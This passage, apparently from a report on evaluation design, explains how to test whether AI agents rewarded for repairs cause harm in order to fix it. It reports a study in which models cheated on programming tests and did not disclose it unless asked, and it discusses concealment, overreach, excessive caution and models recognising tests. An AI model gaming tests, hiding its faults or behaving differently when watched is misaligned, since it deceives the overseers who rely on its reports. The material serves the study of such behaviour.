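Cao and colleagues also measured the effect of late detection, and a tester could measure interim loss the same way. They divided a program's total success over ten days by what it would have achieved if nothing had changed. In the submarine game, this ratio for failing programs was 0.35 if nobody called the agent, 0.46 if the programs' own checks called it, and 0.86 if it was called on the day of the change. The interim loss is one minus this ratio, so a timely call reduced it from 0.65 to 0.14. With the programs' own checks, replacing Codex with a perfect repairer would have added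 only 0.01 to the ratio, so rewarding earlier detection could have helped far more than rewarding better repairs.

Some repairs made programs worse at what they could already do. After repair sessions in AppWorld, 1 of Codex's 58 programs did less than half as well as before in the original environment. The same was true of 14 of 64, 13 of 61 and 13 of 56 programs for the three open models, or more than a fifth each. These programs would fail if the change were reversed. Cao and colleagues also ran Codex repair sessions on the submarine game when nothing had changed. The average score rose by 15%, but 4 of the 40 programs lost more than a tenth of their score. A test of a repair incentive should include false alarms of this kind, because an agent rewarded for repairs has a reason to find something to fix.

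This study did not reward agents for repair, and the failures came from changes in the agents' surroundings rather than from damage the agents had done. The results don't show how an incentive would affect either ability, but they are a reason to tell the agent about the harm in some test runs and leave it to notice in others. A test with only recovery tasks, like that of Li and colleagues, could not reveal that an agent had started to break more things.

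### Planting hazards and finished results

Ordinary tasks may offer few chances for a break-and-repair cycle, so the tester should plant hazards where a careful agent has no need to touch them. A planted hazard is something the agent could easily damage and easily repair, such as a settings file with a backup beside it. Other runs should contain a similar file with no backup. Any sensible agent may be less careful with a file it can restore, so a difference in care between the two files is evidence of a cycle only if it is larger for the rewarded agent than for the matched one.

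*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that researchers often study ways of undoing changes but almost never measure how well agents recover. It recommends planting corrupted records, outdated facts and half-finished changes, then scoring how often the agent recovers, how much is lost and what resources recovery takes. Some of the planted damage should be other people's responsibility, to test whether the agent repairs things outside its remit.

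Testing for unwanted undoing requires tasks whose result the agent could reverse after collecting its reward. The gridworld with the vase on the conveyor belt was one such test. A tester could also ask an office agent to cancel a subscription, reward it for doing so, and then give it more work in the same account. The tester should vary how much time is left after the reward, since offsetting may appear only in long tasks.

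In some runs, someone should also blame the finished work for a fault it did not cause, as Mao and colleagues did. They measured any damage the agent then did by replaying a fixed list of later events and counting how many failed. In one case, a website's security certificate was blamed, and the replay made 60 secure connections to the site. All of them succeeded if the agent had left the certificate in place and failed if it had removed it. Replaying events can also expose a repair that looks complete but doesn't work.

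### Varying what the overseer can see

The tester can tell the agent, in different runs, that the overseer records both harms and repairs, only repairs, or neither. An agent pursuing the reward would probably cause the most harm when only repairs are recorded, while a careless one would probably cause about the same amount in every condition.

Such statements can have large effects. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. The model cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. One added sentence cut this to 8 if it said that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and to 6 if it said that a person would review the work or that the session was recorded. A sentence that forbade the trick without mentioning observation cut it to 1. The model may have taken the sentences about observation as a hint about what was allowed, so a tester should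 include a plain instruction for comparison.

Ghosh also found that whether models disclosed their cheating depended on whether they were asked. Three Claude models admitted all 55 of their cheats when asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 when they were not asked. A tester who relied on voluntary reports would have missed nearly all the cheating, while one who asked every time would not learn whether an agent reports harm unprompted.

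The table lists what each failure would look like in the results, compared with the matched agent.

| Failure | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| Break-and-repair cycle | More harms, nearly all of them quickly repaired, and mostly where repair is easy |
| Carelessness | More harms, whether or not the agent expects a reward for repair |
| Concealment | The log contains more harms than the agent admits when asked |
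| Superficial repair | The final state passes the checker, but replayed events fail |
| Unwanted undoing | The result is there when the agent is paid and gone later |
| Overreach | More changes to things that neither the task nor the agent's own damage involved |
| Excessive caution | Fewer harms, but also fewer finished tasks |

### What such tests cannot settle

An agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found that each one's internal activity differed between test questions and ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that the model recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. Some of the difference in internal activity may reflect the style of the questions,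 and the study did not measure whether the models behaved better when tested. Still, a tester can't assume that an agent is unaware of a test just because it never mentions one.

More realistic tests help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI tested new models on conversations from real use, drawing on about 1.3 million from August 2025 to March 2026. The models suspected a test about as often as they did in actual use. To test repair, researchers would also need realistic copies of the mailboxes and databases that the agent could damage, which are harder to build.

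Tests can also miss rare harms. If an agent causes no serious harm in 1,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000, which would mean 3,000 serious harms in a million tasks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some requests produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method estimates such rates with about 5% of the samples that simple repetition would need. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that its estimates of how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources varied substantially with the set of prompts. Planted hazards make harm more common in the test, which helps in comparing two agents but does not show how often either would cause harm in use.

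Finally, some effects appear only after the test ends. If an agent deletes a backup while tidying up, nothing is lost until the original fails, which may be years later. The tester can extend the test by replaying later events, such as a disk failure, but only events the tester has thought of. The tester can also keep checking a sample of the agent's real work for months after release, but by the time these checks reveal a mistake, the agent may have made it for thousands of users.
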